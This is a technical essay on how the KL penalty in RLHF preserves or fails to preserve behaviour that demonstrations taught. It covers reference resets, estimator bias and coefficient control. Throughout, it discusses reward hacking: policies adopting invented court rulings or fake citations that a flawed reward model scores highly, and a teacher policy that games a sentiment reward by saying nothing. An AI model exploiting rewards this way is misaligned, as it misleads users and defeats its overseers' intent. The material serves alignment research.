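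### Resets compared with a lower β

Since resets and a lower β share the same optima, any difference between them must come from the path training takes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared the two on summaries of Reddit posts. A large reward model stood in for human judgement and defined the true reward. The researchers trained a smaller proxy on about 278,000 pairs of summaries labelled by the large model. They trained four SFT models against the proxy with a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each response with others to the same prompt. They tuned β separately for each method. For the smallest Pythia model, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with a reset every 200 steps. The table shows how often the true reward favoured the model's summary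 over a human-written one.

| Model | SFT only | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the resets. The researchers also tried a falling schedule, dividing β by 2 in the second interval, by 3 in the third and so on, while keeping the original reference. This did clearly better than a constant β but fell short of resets. Their explanation is that in each interval the reward first climbs quickly and levels off, and then the policy settles into a region where small changes to it barely affect the reward. The proxy is more accurate in such flat regions, and a reset lets training continue from there. Longer intervals worked better, which fits the explanation.

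Resets did not show the same advantage on a second task. On general instructions, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, three sizes of Qwen2.5 scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with resets, and 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with an ordinary KL penalty. With DPO on the summaries, resets changed the win rate by between −1.4 and +1.8 points. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* cites a comparison that favoured a moving reference, so the evidence on whether moving the reference helps DPO is mixed.

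None of these scores measures whether the model kept the behaviour that the SFT data taught. A summary can beat a human-written one while dropping every feature of that behaviour. The study also plots true reward against divergence from the initial model, and resets did better than every fixed β, but the divergence doesn't show which behaviours changed.

There is also reason to doubt that resets would protect the hedges. If the flatness explanation is right, resets help with exploits that depend on a narrow trick, such as a particular arrangement of brackets. A reward model that scores confident answers higher does so on nearly every prompt and wording, so its error is probably a broad plateau rather than a narrow peak. The researchers warn that their approach could favour regions that are flat but wrong. Counting hedges at each reset would show whether they survive for a given model and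 reward.

### An option that the reference almost excludes

A reference that gives almost no probability to one option can also lead training to choose badly between the others, as Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Their proof uses three options. For the church question, these could be a brief "probably the 1340s" (option A), a bare "1342" (option B), and a full account of the conflicting records (option C).

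Nearly all users value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. One user in 2,000 is filling in a quiz and values B at 1 and the others at 0. On average, A is worth about 0.1 and B 0.0005. When users compare two answers, they prefer the first with probability σ(s · (difference in value)), where s = 10 measures how consistent their choices are. The paper calls this number β, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient.

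Suppose C appears in the comparison data about 20,000 times as often as A or B, so that almost every judgement of A or B is a comparison with C. An ordinary user picks A over C about once in 8,100 comparisons and B over C about once in 22,000. The quiz users pick B over C almost every time and A over C half the time. Across all users, A beats C in 3.7 of every 10,000 comparisons and B beats C in 5.5. A reward model gives each option a single score and fits the common comparisons first, so it scores B about 0.3 points above A. Users prefer A to B in 73% of direct comparisons, but these are too rare to change the result.

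With no KL penalty, this error would be harmless, because C has the highest reward and the policy would choose it. But the reference in this example splits its probability evenly between A and B and gives C almost nothing. Gölz and colleagues limit the policy's divergence to log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is exactly enough to move from an even split to either A or B alone, but not enough to make C common. The policy therefore chooses B, which the reward model scores above A, even though B is worth only 1/200 as much to the average user. As s grows, the worst such ratio grows exponentially, whereas without the KL limit it grows no faster than s².

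At the usual penalty coefficients, the proof applies only if C's reference probability is extremely small. In this example, the reward model scores C about 7.5 points above B, so at β = 0.1 the best policy would choose C unless its reference probability were below roughly 10^−33. But even if C has a probability of one in a billion, a run with 100,000 samples will almost certainly never produce it, so the choice in training is still between A and B.

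The example also depends on C being common in the comparison data but absent from the reference. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the outcome can be when the comparisons come from the reference itself. They also show that a different method, Nash learning from human feedback, avoids the problem. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the same KL limit would beat in direct comparisons. In this example, it would choose A. At s = 10, its result is always within a factor of about 5 of the best available.

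### A rule for keeping authored content

A developer who mainly wants to keep what the demonstrations specify should use the full-sized SFT model as the only reference and leave it fixed. Before RL, the developer should sample from it on the prompts that matter and count how often it produces the authored behaviour, the known exploits, and any good response that the reward is supposed to make more common. If the counts are wrong, changing the demonstrations and repeating SFT is better than looking for another reference. Distillation can wait until the end, and the comparisons for the reward model should come from the SFT model's own responses.

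A model other than the demonstration-trained one should serve as a reference only if the developer would accept its answers to the authored prompts unchanged. If there are several references, it must also give the authored responses a reasonable probability, because a low probability under any one reference effectively prevents the policy from producing them.

If the reward stops improving too early, the developer should first lower β and keep the original reference, since they can reverse that change. Resetting the reference to the current policy is justified when the policy still passes the checks that the SFT model passed, so that the developer would accept it as the new standard. After every reset, the developer should keep recording the divergence from the original SFT model, even though it is no longer part of the objective.

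## Prompts that the demonstrations do not cover

An SFT model assigns probabilities to answers on every prompt, including prompts unlike any in its demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrations of hedging covered churches, drug doses and election results, and a user asks whether a clause in a tenancy agreement is enforceable. The KL penalty pulls the policy toward the SFT model's answers to this question just as strongly as it does for questions about churches, although no demonstration author decided how the model should answer questions about tenancy.

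The KL penalty's usefulness on a prompt that the demonstrations do not cover depends on how the SFT model generalizes to it. The SFT model may put nearly all its probability on a bad answer, so that moving to a better one incurs a large penalty. It may also leave a little probability on answers that no demonstrator would give, which keeps the penalty for them small enough for the reward to outweigh.

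### A reference that is certain and wrong

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found false certainty in simulated robots. A robot's action is a list of numbers, such as the torque at each joint. The usual reference is a neural network that outputs a mean action μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀ for every state of the robot. The researchers fitted it to expert demonstrations by maximum likelihood, the same principle that SFT uses. If the policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its divergence from the reference, for one of these numbers, is

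log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − 1/2.

Because σ₀² is in the denominator, a small σ₀ makes the penalty for any disagreement very large. With σ = 0.1 and the two means 0.2 apart, the divergence is 0.8 nats if σ₀ = 0.2, 60 nats if σ₀ = 0.02, and over 6,200 nats if σ₀ = 0.002. The penalty's gradient also grows as 1/σ₀², and Rudner and colleagues prove that it goes to infinity as σ₀ goes to zero.

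In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the reference's standard deviation, σ₀, was fairly small along the expert's trajectories and close to zero away from them. Maximum likelihood training scores the network only on states in the demonstrations, so nothing keeps σ₀ large elsewhere. If the reference instead became less certain in unfamiliar states, anchoring to it there would do little harm.

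To separate the effect of certainty from that of accuracy, the researchers took a reference policy whose mean actions earned 60% of the best possible return and set its variance by hand to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance fell, the penalty and its gradients exploded and the policy being trained learned less. Values below 0.001 caused arithmetic overflow.

Their remedy replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts by comparing a new state with all the stored demonstrations. Its variance is small near the demonstrations and rises with distance from them, so the penalty keeps the policy close to the expert near the demonstrations and leaves it freer elsewhere. They tested it on three walking and running robots, with 15 demonstrations each, and on a five-fingered hand that had to rotate a pen or open a door, with 25 demonstrations per task and a reward only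 for success. On the door task, the policy reached a stable success rate of 90% within 100,000 interactions. AWAC, the previous best method, needed four times as many, and most other methods learned nothing useful.

In the most convincing experiment, several references had the same mean actions, which opened the door about 80% of the time, and differed only in how their variance was computed. With the Gaussian process variance, the trained policy succeeded nearly every time. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles, it succeeded at most 20% of the time, which was worse than using the mean actions alone. The network variances had a floor of about 0.01, but even without extremely small variances, the penalty still pulled the policy towards poor actions in states where it should have been weak.

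The explosion does not occur in this form in language models. If a token becomes ten times less likely under the reference, the penalty for using it rises by 2.3 nats, whereas making σ₀ ten times smaller multiplies the robot's penalty by about a hundred. The exploding gradient also requires differentiating the reference's density with respect to the action, which is impossible with discrete tokens. However, the penalty still pulls the language model towards poor guesses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models rarely give a token a probability of exactly zero but that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small, so many mildly disfavoured tokens can add up to a large penalty.

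It is less clear how often SFT makes language models overconfident. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found overconfidence on a general knowledge test after instruction tuning, regardless of the dataset used, and attributed it to the difference between training and test questions. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found no consistent effect: SFT made confidence scores a worse guide to quality in 112 of 216 configurations of several models and tasks, and a better one in the other 104. Reward training may not correct overconfidence where it occurs, since Leng and colleagues (2025), cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), found that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct.

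Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, tried something close to the robot remedy on a small language model. They trained GPT-2 to add numbers of up to N digits in written steps, then used reinforcement learning on longer numbers. Most failures came from a few tokens where the model treated the longer number as if it were shorter, and the model was less certain at those tokens than elsewhere. The researchers therefore multiplied the penalty at each token by a power of the reference's certainty,

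(H_max − H) / H_max,

where H is the entropy of the reference's next-token distribution and H_max is the largest value it could have. The factor is 1 if the reference puts everything on one token and 0 if it spreads its probability evenly. Starting from a model trained on up to 7 digits, the weighted penalty gave much better 8-digit addition than the ordinary one, under which the policy often reverted to the reference's original probabilities. But the weighting helps only if the reference is uncertain where it is wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not address overconfidence. The gap in certainty also shrank from 0.33 to 0.13 as the initial training went from 3 digits to 7.

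### A reference that leaves too much open

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a KL penalty to the SFT model may not keep the policy close to the demonstrator. Fitting the demonstrations makes KL(demonstrator ‖ SFT model) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy ‖ SFT model) small. The developer also wants KL(policy ‖ demonstrator) to be small, but this does not follow, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality.

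Suppose the demonstrator never invents a court ruling, but the SFT model invents one in 1% of its answers about tenancies. The demonstrator's divergence from the SFT model is then only log(1/0.99), or 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the SFT model receives no penalty, even though its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite. A policy that invents a ruling in every answer receives a penalty of 4.6 nats.

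Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction, which treats every computer program as a possible model of the demonstrator and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−length in bits). Once an event that is simple to describe happens for the first time, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward from then on while its total divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed bound. The bound depends on how many bits it takes to specify the event, the reward function and the target reward level, but not on how long the policy runs, how many demonstrations the imitator was trained on or how well the demonstrator behaved.

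The proof pairs every program that models the demonstrator with a slightly longer one, which behaves identically until an event that has never happened in the demonstrations and maximises reward afterwards. Both programs therefore fit the demonstrations equally well. If the second is Δ bits longer, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the first one's. The imitator therefore gives reward-maximising behaviour at least that share of its probability, and switching to that behaviour adds at most 0.69 nats of KL divergence per extra bit. Some simple events occur as demonstrations accumulate, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

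The researchers tested the idea with Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation and Mixtral wrote the student's. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and that score was the policy's reward. Mixtral also served as the reference model. The researchers could not find a fixed per-token penalty that worked, because the policy either stopped responding to it after finding a high-reward strategy or never started to learn. Instead, they built a hard limit on KL divergence into the policy, set at 10 or 20 nats for a whole 256-token episode.

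With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher policy learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and empty lines are short, so many fit into one episode. The policy used much of its KL budget on the first few silences. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added almost nothing to the KL divergence. With 10 nats, the policy did the same less completely. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%.

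The researchers then doubled the episode length and kept the same total KL budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty lines were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. So a low average divergence per token is not evidence that a long conversation stays normal.

A KL limit of 10 nats lets a policy settle on behaviour that the reference produces once in about 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence, and conclude that the policy is further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. Their doubt is a guess about Mixtral's training data, which may contain many unfilled templates. As they acknowledge, the experiment also does not test their claim that reward-maximising policies are generally simple, because the simplicity of silence is unrelated to its high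 reward.

SFT models meet the theorem's assumptions only loosely, since none of them assigns weight to every computable explanation of its data. Maximum likelihood heavily penalises a model for ruling out something that then appears in the data, so SFT models share some of the ideal imitator's tendency to avoid ruling things out. But the robot reference policies that Rudner and colleagues fitted by maximum likelihood ruled out far too much. The theorem also proves only that a reward-maximising policy with a small KL penalty exists, not that training will find it.

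The length of the task also matters, because the policy incurs most of the KL penalty only once. At β = 0.1, a switch that adds 50 nats of KL divergence lowers the objective by 5 points. That outweighs any gain on a single answer about a tenancy, where the reward can rise by perhaps one point, but it is trivial for an agent that can gain a point at each of a thousand steps. The theorem is therefore a greater concern for long-running agents than for models that answer one question at a time.

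### Imitators and rewards that assume the worst

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every model of the demonstrator that is still reasonably plausible and gives each response the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models remain for the tenancy question:

| | Hedged answer | Flat answer | Invented ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
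| Model 2 | 80% | 19.9% | 0.1% |
| Model 3 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 70% | 9% | 0% |

The bottom row adds up to 79%, and in the remaining 21% of cases the imitator asks a human for help. If the true demonstrator is among the models, the imitator never gives a response more probability than the demonstrator does, so any limit on divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the demonstrator. Requests for help become rare over time, but nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. An ensemble of networks might approximate it, though Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on one where failures could be catastrophic. Ensembles also did not fully prevent the false certainty in the robot experiments.

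In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something no demonstrator could do. Another argued that rewards generalise further than behaviour, because a person can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria without being able to produce the steps that lead to it. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method limits superhuman performance.

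Later work puts the pessimism into the reward. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) have the agent consider a large negative reward possible even though true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, the agent avoids untried schemes that might lead to the loss, and it hands control to a safe mentor whenever its predicted value falls below a threshold. They prove that the agent, when acting by itself, never triggers a simple, checkable event before a mentor has triggered it. This closes the loophole in the earlier theorem, again for an idealised agent. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tested a practical version. The policy did much better with a KL penalty than without one when the reward model was ordinary, but it did better without the penalty when the reward model was trained to be pessimistic, even though the policy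 then moved far from the reference.

### What more demonstrations buy

Tiapkin and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, prove a positive result about the same procedure. An expert supplies N demonstrations, a cloned policy imitates them, and reinforcement learning maximises reward minus β times the divergence from the clone. Write V for a policy's average true reward and suppose that training gets within ε of the best possible objective. The result must then score at least as well as the expert would, minus ε:

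V(policy) − β · KL(policy ‖ clone) ≥ V(expert) − β · KL(expert ‖ clone) − ε.

The divergence on the left is never negative, so dropping it leaves

V(policy) ≥ V(expert) − β · KL(expert ‖ clone) − ε.

The loss from the penalty is therefore at most β times the cloning error, which Tiapkin and colleagues prove shrinks roughly as 1/N. With twice as many demonstrations, the developer can double β without weakening the guarantee. A higher β makes learning faster, because the number of episodes needed is proportional to 1/(β · ε). The number of episodes is then proportional to 1/(N · ε²), compared with 1/ε² without demonstrations, so doubling the demonstrations halves the number of episodes needed.

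The same rate holds if the reward comes from human comparisons of the clone's own responses, given enough demonstrations and comparisons. But if the expert always acts the same way in a given situation, that many demonstrations already make the clone nearly optimal, and reward training adds nothing.

The guarantee requires an expert who is close to optimal on the true reward and a learning algorithm that deliberately explores actions whose value it does not know. PPO does not explore this way. The guarantee also requires either a limited number of situations or known features in which rewards and transitions are linear. Language has too many situations for the first option, because the bound grows with the cube of their number and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token texts.

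One further assumption explains why false certainty does not spoil the result. The clone must give every action some minimum probability. In the simplest case, it gives an action the probability

(times the expert chose it here + 1) / (times the expert was here + number of actions).

In a situation with four possible actions and no demonstrations, the clone assigns each action a probability of 25%. After 16 demonstrations of the same action, it assigns that action 85% and each of the others 5%. The clone is therefore uncertain wherever the expert gave no guidance. The Gaussian process is also uncertain there, but the robot networks were not.

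The theory also averages cloning error over the situations the expert encounters. If tenancy questions are rare or absent among those situations, the average error can be very low even if the clone answers such questions very badly.

### Why the failures need opposite corrections

Being open to unusual responses does no harm in Tiapkin and colleagues' result because their reward is accurate and gives bad responses low scores. Cohen and colleagues assume a flawed reward, which can give a bad response a high score. The next table applies the formula for the best policy to the tenancy question, with β = 0.1. The reward model assigns 0 to a flat answer, 0.5 to a hedged answer and 1 to an invented ruling.

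| Reference model | Hedged before | Invented before | Hedged after | Invented after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely certain | 0.1% | 1 in a billion | 13% | 0.002% |
| Too open | 49.5% | 1% | 25% | 75% |
| Unsure only between flat and hedged answers | 50% | 1 in a million | 99% | 0.03% |

If the reference model is falsely certain, lowering β to 0.05 raises the share of hedged answers to 94%, with 2% invented rulings. If the reference model is too open, β has to increase, and even the value that gives the most hedged answers, about 0.26, leaves 11% invented rulings. A training run normally uses one β for all prompts, so no value suits an SFT model that is falsely certain about tenancies and too open about tax.

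### Testing coverage before training

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure of what a reference leaves out. For responses y drawn from the demonstrator, the coverage profile at scale N is the probability that

π_demonstrator(y) / π_ref(y) ≥ N.

Coverage at N = 1,000 is measured by the share of the demonstrator's responses that the reference makes at least 1,000 times less likely than the demonstrator does. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the demonstrator's probability to the reference's, so it only loosely limits how often that ratio is extreme. A divergence of 2 nats guarantees only that the share is at most 34%. In a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the divergence improved throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is not necessarily the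 best reference.

Nobody can calculate the coverage profile exactly, because the demonstrator's probabilities are unknown. *TailSFT* (2026) uses a stand-in called pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled responses is good. K should be close to the number of responses per prompt that reinforcement learning will sample, since training can reinforce only responses that it samples.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much the starting probability matters by rewarding models for producing a film quotation. A model that produced it in 3.5% of samples before reinforcement learning ended at 99.9%, one that started at 0.5% ended at 10%, and one that started at 0.3% ended at 0.7%. Models that never produced it in 10,000 samples never learned it. These models differ in size, but the researchers also used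 fine-tuning to change the starting probability within a single model. Fine-tuning raised one 8-billion-parameter model from 0% to 43%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 100%.

A graded reward weakens this limit. On a competition mathematics problem, a model that started at 4% reached 10% when the reward counted only the final answer, and 92% when it also gave credit for intermediate steps. Reward models also give graded scores, so they may lead a policy step by step to an exploit that the reference model would never produce.

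Sampling can easily miss rare exploits. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) calculates that if a behaviour never appears in 1,024 samples, its true probability could still be as high as 0.29%, at 95% confidence. At a low β, that is enough for an exploit to take over. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared ways to estimate probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects the estimate for having searched, worked best in small transformers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the most susceptible prompts in a small test set to forecast rare behaviours across the much larger number of prompts in deployment, but the forecast can fail if users' prompts differ from the test prompts.

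For a language model, the developer can have the demonstrators answer a few hundred prompts unlike those in the demonstrations. The developer can then compute the probability that the SFT model assigns to each token of these answers, which requires no sampling and works even if a whole answer has a probability of 10^−20. Tokens with very low probabilities show where the penalty will oppose the wanted answer. Any exact wording is improbable, so the developer should compare these probabilities with those for new answers to familiar kinds of question. The developer should also sample from the SFT model on both sets of prompts and compare its certainty with its accuracy. If it is equally certain on both sets but wrong more often on the unfamiliar one, it has the same fault as the robot networks.

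The developer can correct either fault by collecting new demonstrations on the prompts where the model fails, and can leave those prompts out of reinforcement learning until then. When the demonstrators can't answer a question, they can write a response that refers the user to someone who can, such as a housing lawyer. A model trained on these responses is a crude version of the imitator that asks for help.

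## Applying the penalty and setting its coefficient

Once the SFT model answers sensibly on the prompts that matter, the developer must implement the penalty and choose its coefficient, β. Setting β = 0.1 can produce the penalty in the formula, a penalty in the opposite direction, or no penalty at all, depending on how the code estimates the divergence and where it applies the estimate.

### Estimates of the divergence and their gradients

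Nobody can sum over every possible response, so the code estimates the divergence from responses that the policy has just written. For a sampled response, let δ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Three estimates are common:

k1 = −log δ

k2 = ½ · (log δ)²

k3 = δ − 1 − log δ.

When the SFT model in the church example hedges 80% of the time and the policy hedges 50%, the true divergence is 0.22 nats. k1 is −0.47 for a hedged answer and 0.92 for a confident one, and it averages 0.22. k3 is 0.13 for a hedged answer and 0.32 for a confident one, so it has the same average with a smaller spread. k2 averages 0.27, which slightly overestimates the divergence.

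Training depends on the gradient of the estimate, however, and an accurate estimate can have a useless gradient. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out what each estimate does in the reward and in the loss. In the reward, the code subtracts β times the estimate from the response's score and treats the result as a fixed number. In the loss, which training minimises, the code adds β times the estimate and differentiates through the estimate. PPO normally puts k1 in the reward, and GRPO puts k3 in the loss.

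Putting k1 in the loss does nothing useful, because the reference model's probability is a constant and disappears on differentiation. The remaining term pushes down every sampled response equally, and those pushes average to zero. Liu and colleagues confirmed this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,300 mathematics problems with β = 0.5. The model's average score on mathematics benchmarks was 19.0 before training. It rose to 41.4 with no penalty and 41.8 with k1 in the loss. With k2 or k3 in the loss, the penalty had an effect, and the scores were 29.6 and 31.4 respectively.

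If the whole response counts as a single choice, either k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss gives the intended gradient on average. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same result for k2 at a single token. Over a long response the two differ, because a loss term penalizes each token only for its own ratio, while a penalty in the reward also penalizes an early token for the divergence of the later tokens it leads to. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss, and found that only k1 in the reward has an unbiased gradient for the whole response.

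The worst of their four combinations was k3 in the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and training partly or completely collapsed at every value. The church example may explain why. If the policy hedges only one answer in a hundred, k3 is about 75 for a hedged answer and 0.8 for a confident one, so subtracting k3 from the reward penalizes the policy for returning to the authored behaviour. In this example, the term starts pushing the policy away from the SFT model once about two thirds of its answers are confident.

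### A penalty in the opposite direction

With k3 in the loss, training is stable, but the average gradient belongs to KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π_ref). This changes which behaviour survives. Suppose that one kind of answer earns a point more than all others and has probability q under the reference model. Under the reversed penalty, its share p in the best policy satisfies

p · (1 − p) = β · (p − q).

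The table applies this equation and the earlier formula for the intended penalty to two cases. In the first, the SFT model hedges 80% of the time, and confident answers earn the extra point. In the second, answers that cite the invented archive reference earn the extra point, and the SFT model produces one such answer in a thousand.

| β | Hedges left, k1 in reward | Hedges left, k3 in loss | Exploitation, k1 in reward | Exploitation, k3 in loss |
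|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 35% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 15% | 13% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 8% | 96% | 90% |

At low β, putting k3 in the loss keeps far more of the hedges, because the reversed divergence becomes infinite if a common answer disappears. But it does little to stop a rare exploit from spreading. At β = 0.5, the exploit makes up half of all answers under the reversed penalty and fewer than one in a hundred under the unreversed one. Under the reversed penalty, the exploit's final share is close to 1 − β however rare it was initially, so improving the demonstrations no longer protects against it unless the exploit becomes too rare for training to sample.

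These figures treat an answer as one choice and describe the average gradient. Individual updates are much noisier. When the policy hedges once in a thousand answers, the pull back towards hedging comes from that one sample, which gets a weight of about 800 instead of the 6.7 that the intended penalty would give it. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of these weights equals the chi-squared divergence between the two models, which can be enormous even when the KL divergence is moderate.

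Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss at a low coefficient, β = 0.05. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions unlike the training problems. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% and 4%, so the advantage was consistent but not always largest on unfamiliar tasks. The 7-billion-parameter runs at β = 0.5 went slightly the other way, with k2 in the loss scoring below k3. The k2 policies also stayed closer to the reference, so k2 was probably just the stronger penalty at that setting, and a comparison at one nominal β cannot separate the quality of a gradient from its strength.

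### Normalised rewards and reused samples

Algorithms often rescale rewards during training, which can change the penalty's effective coefficient even when its set value, β, stays fixed. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and divides their rewards by the standard deviation within that group, but it leaves the penalty unscaled. In the original units of reward, the effective coefficient is β times the group's standard deviation. If half of the responses pass an automated check that gives a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the standard deviation is 0.5 and a β of 0.1 acts like 0.05. If one in a hundred passes, the same β acts like about 0.01.

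Reward models can produce much smaller spreads. Liu and colleagues give the example of four responses, two scoring 0.99999 and two scoring 1.00001. Normalization turns the difference into 1.7 points, so a β of 0.1 acts like a β of roughly 0.000001 on the original scores. This undermines the equal-reward rule, by which wordings with the same reward keep the proportions they had in the demonstrations. Two hedges that the reward model scores almost identically will differ in the fifth decimal place, and normalization makes that noise look like a strong preference. Liu and colleagues suggest a lower limit on the standard deviation, for example 0.1. The variant Dr. GRPO also avoids the problem, because it subtracts the group's average without dividing. PPO code that subtracts the penalty before normalizing the total keeps the reward and the penalty in proportion.

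Reusing samples causes another error. PPO often makes several updates from one batch, and after the first update the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this by weighting each response by its new probability divided by its old one. A penalty inside the reward gets the same correction, but Liu and colleagues found that code with the penalty in the loss usually omits the correction.

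A short test can catch the worst of these faults. The developer starts the policy from a checkpoint that has already diverged from the reference, sets every reward to zero and trains for a few dozen steps. A working penalty reduces the divergence, while k1 in the loss leaves it roughly unchanged. To check the penalty's strength, the developer can train on a prompt with two permitted answers and known rewards, then compare the final proportions with the formula. Some mismatch will remain even when the code is correct, since Song and Zhu found that short runs behaved as if β were about three times its nominal value.

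### Fixing the divergence instead of the coefficient

The early work on language models let β vary. In Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, the course that accompanies his textbook, the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used takes this form. The developer chooses a target divergence, and after each batch the code computes

e = (measured KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2,

and then multiplies β by 1 + 0.1 · e. If the policy has moved too far, β grows, and if it has hardly moved, β shrinks. Each step changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes about 35 steps. The original PPO paper had a cruder version that doubled or halved the coefficient.

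Adaptive control makes runs comparable, because different random seeds end at about the same divergence. It also makes a broken penalty easy to spot, because β keeps rising but the divergence doesn't fall. But most developers have gone back to a small fixed β. The open-source library TRL has removed its adaptive controller, and the training code open-instruct uses a constant β of 0.05.

A fixed β is also easier to reason about for authored behaviour. The formula predicts what a given β preserves, whereas a divergence target limits only the total, which any change in the policy can use up. Adopting the one-in-a-thousand exploit in every answer adds 6.9 nats of divergence on the prompts where it works. If it works on a tenth of the prompts, the average divergence rises by only 0.7 nats, and a controller with a target of 5 nats may lower β further. A developer who uses a controller should record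 β throughout and treat its final value as one of the run's results.

### Clipping and the pull to the SFT model

PPO also uses clipping to limit how far each update can move the policy. If an update has already changed a response's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, clipping removes the incentive to change it further in the same direction. Clipping therefore keeps the policy near its recent version, while the KL penalty pulls it towards the SFT model. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that the two restrictions confine the policy to the region where both are satisfied, and that this region shrinks as training moves the policy away from the SFT model.

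They replace the arrangement with a single penalty that has two parts:

β · [ α · KL(π ‖ SFT model) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ current policy) ].

The double penalty equals a penalty towards one distribution, by the same algebra that combines several reference models. That distribution is proportional to the SFT model's probabilities to the power α times the current policy's to the power 1 − α. They compared ordinary PPO with two versions that use the double penalty, on 1,000 test prompts that ask for help, with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as judge. Ordinary PPO beat the starting model in 80.9% of comparisons, the double penalty without clipping in 88.4%, and the double penalty with clipping in 90.4%.

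β has a different meaning here than in an ordinary penalty. If each round of training reached its optimum, the process would settle at the best policy for an ordinary penalty with coefficient α · β. In the church example with β = 1 and α = 0.5, the share of hedged answers falls from 80% to 60% in the first round, then to 47%, and eventually to 35%, the same share an ordinary penalty with β = 0.5 would produce. With the paper's experimental values of α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the long-run coefficient for the pull toward the SFT model is only 0.005. Unlike repeated reference resets, the process does settle as long as α is above zero. At α = 0, He and colleagues saw needlessly long responses, 8% of which never reached an end marker.

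This makes the gain harder to interpret. The clipping range moves with the policy, so clipping alone should slow training without changing the best policy for the penalised objective. Part of the improvement may come from a weaker pull toward the SFT model. He and colleagues plot reward against divergence, and their full method earns more reward than its rivals at equal divergence. But for that method they plot the weighted divergence from both models, which understates the distance from the SFT model alone. A developer who adopts the double penalty for faster training should measure that distance separately.

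### Measured sweeps

The best-known sweeps of the KL coefficient date from 2022 to 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. At a given divergence from the starting model, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but not the true reward. In their set-up, the penalty was therefore no better than stopping an unpenalised run earlier, although they warned that the result might depend on other training settings.

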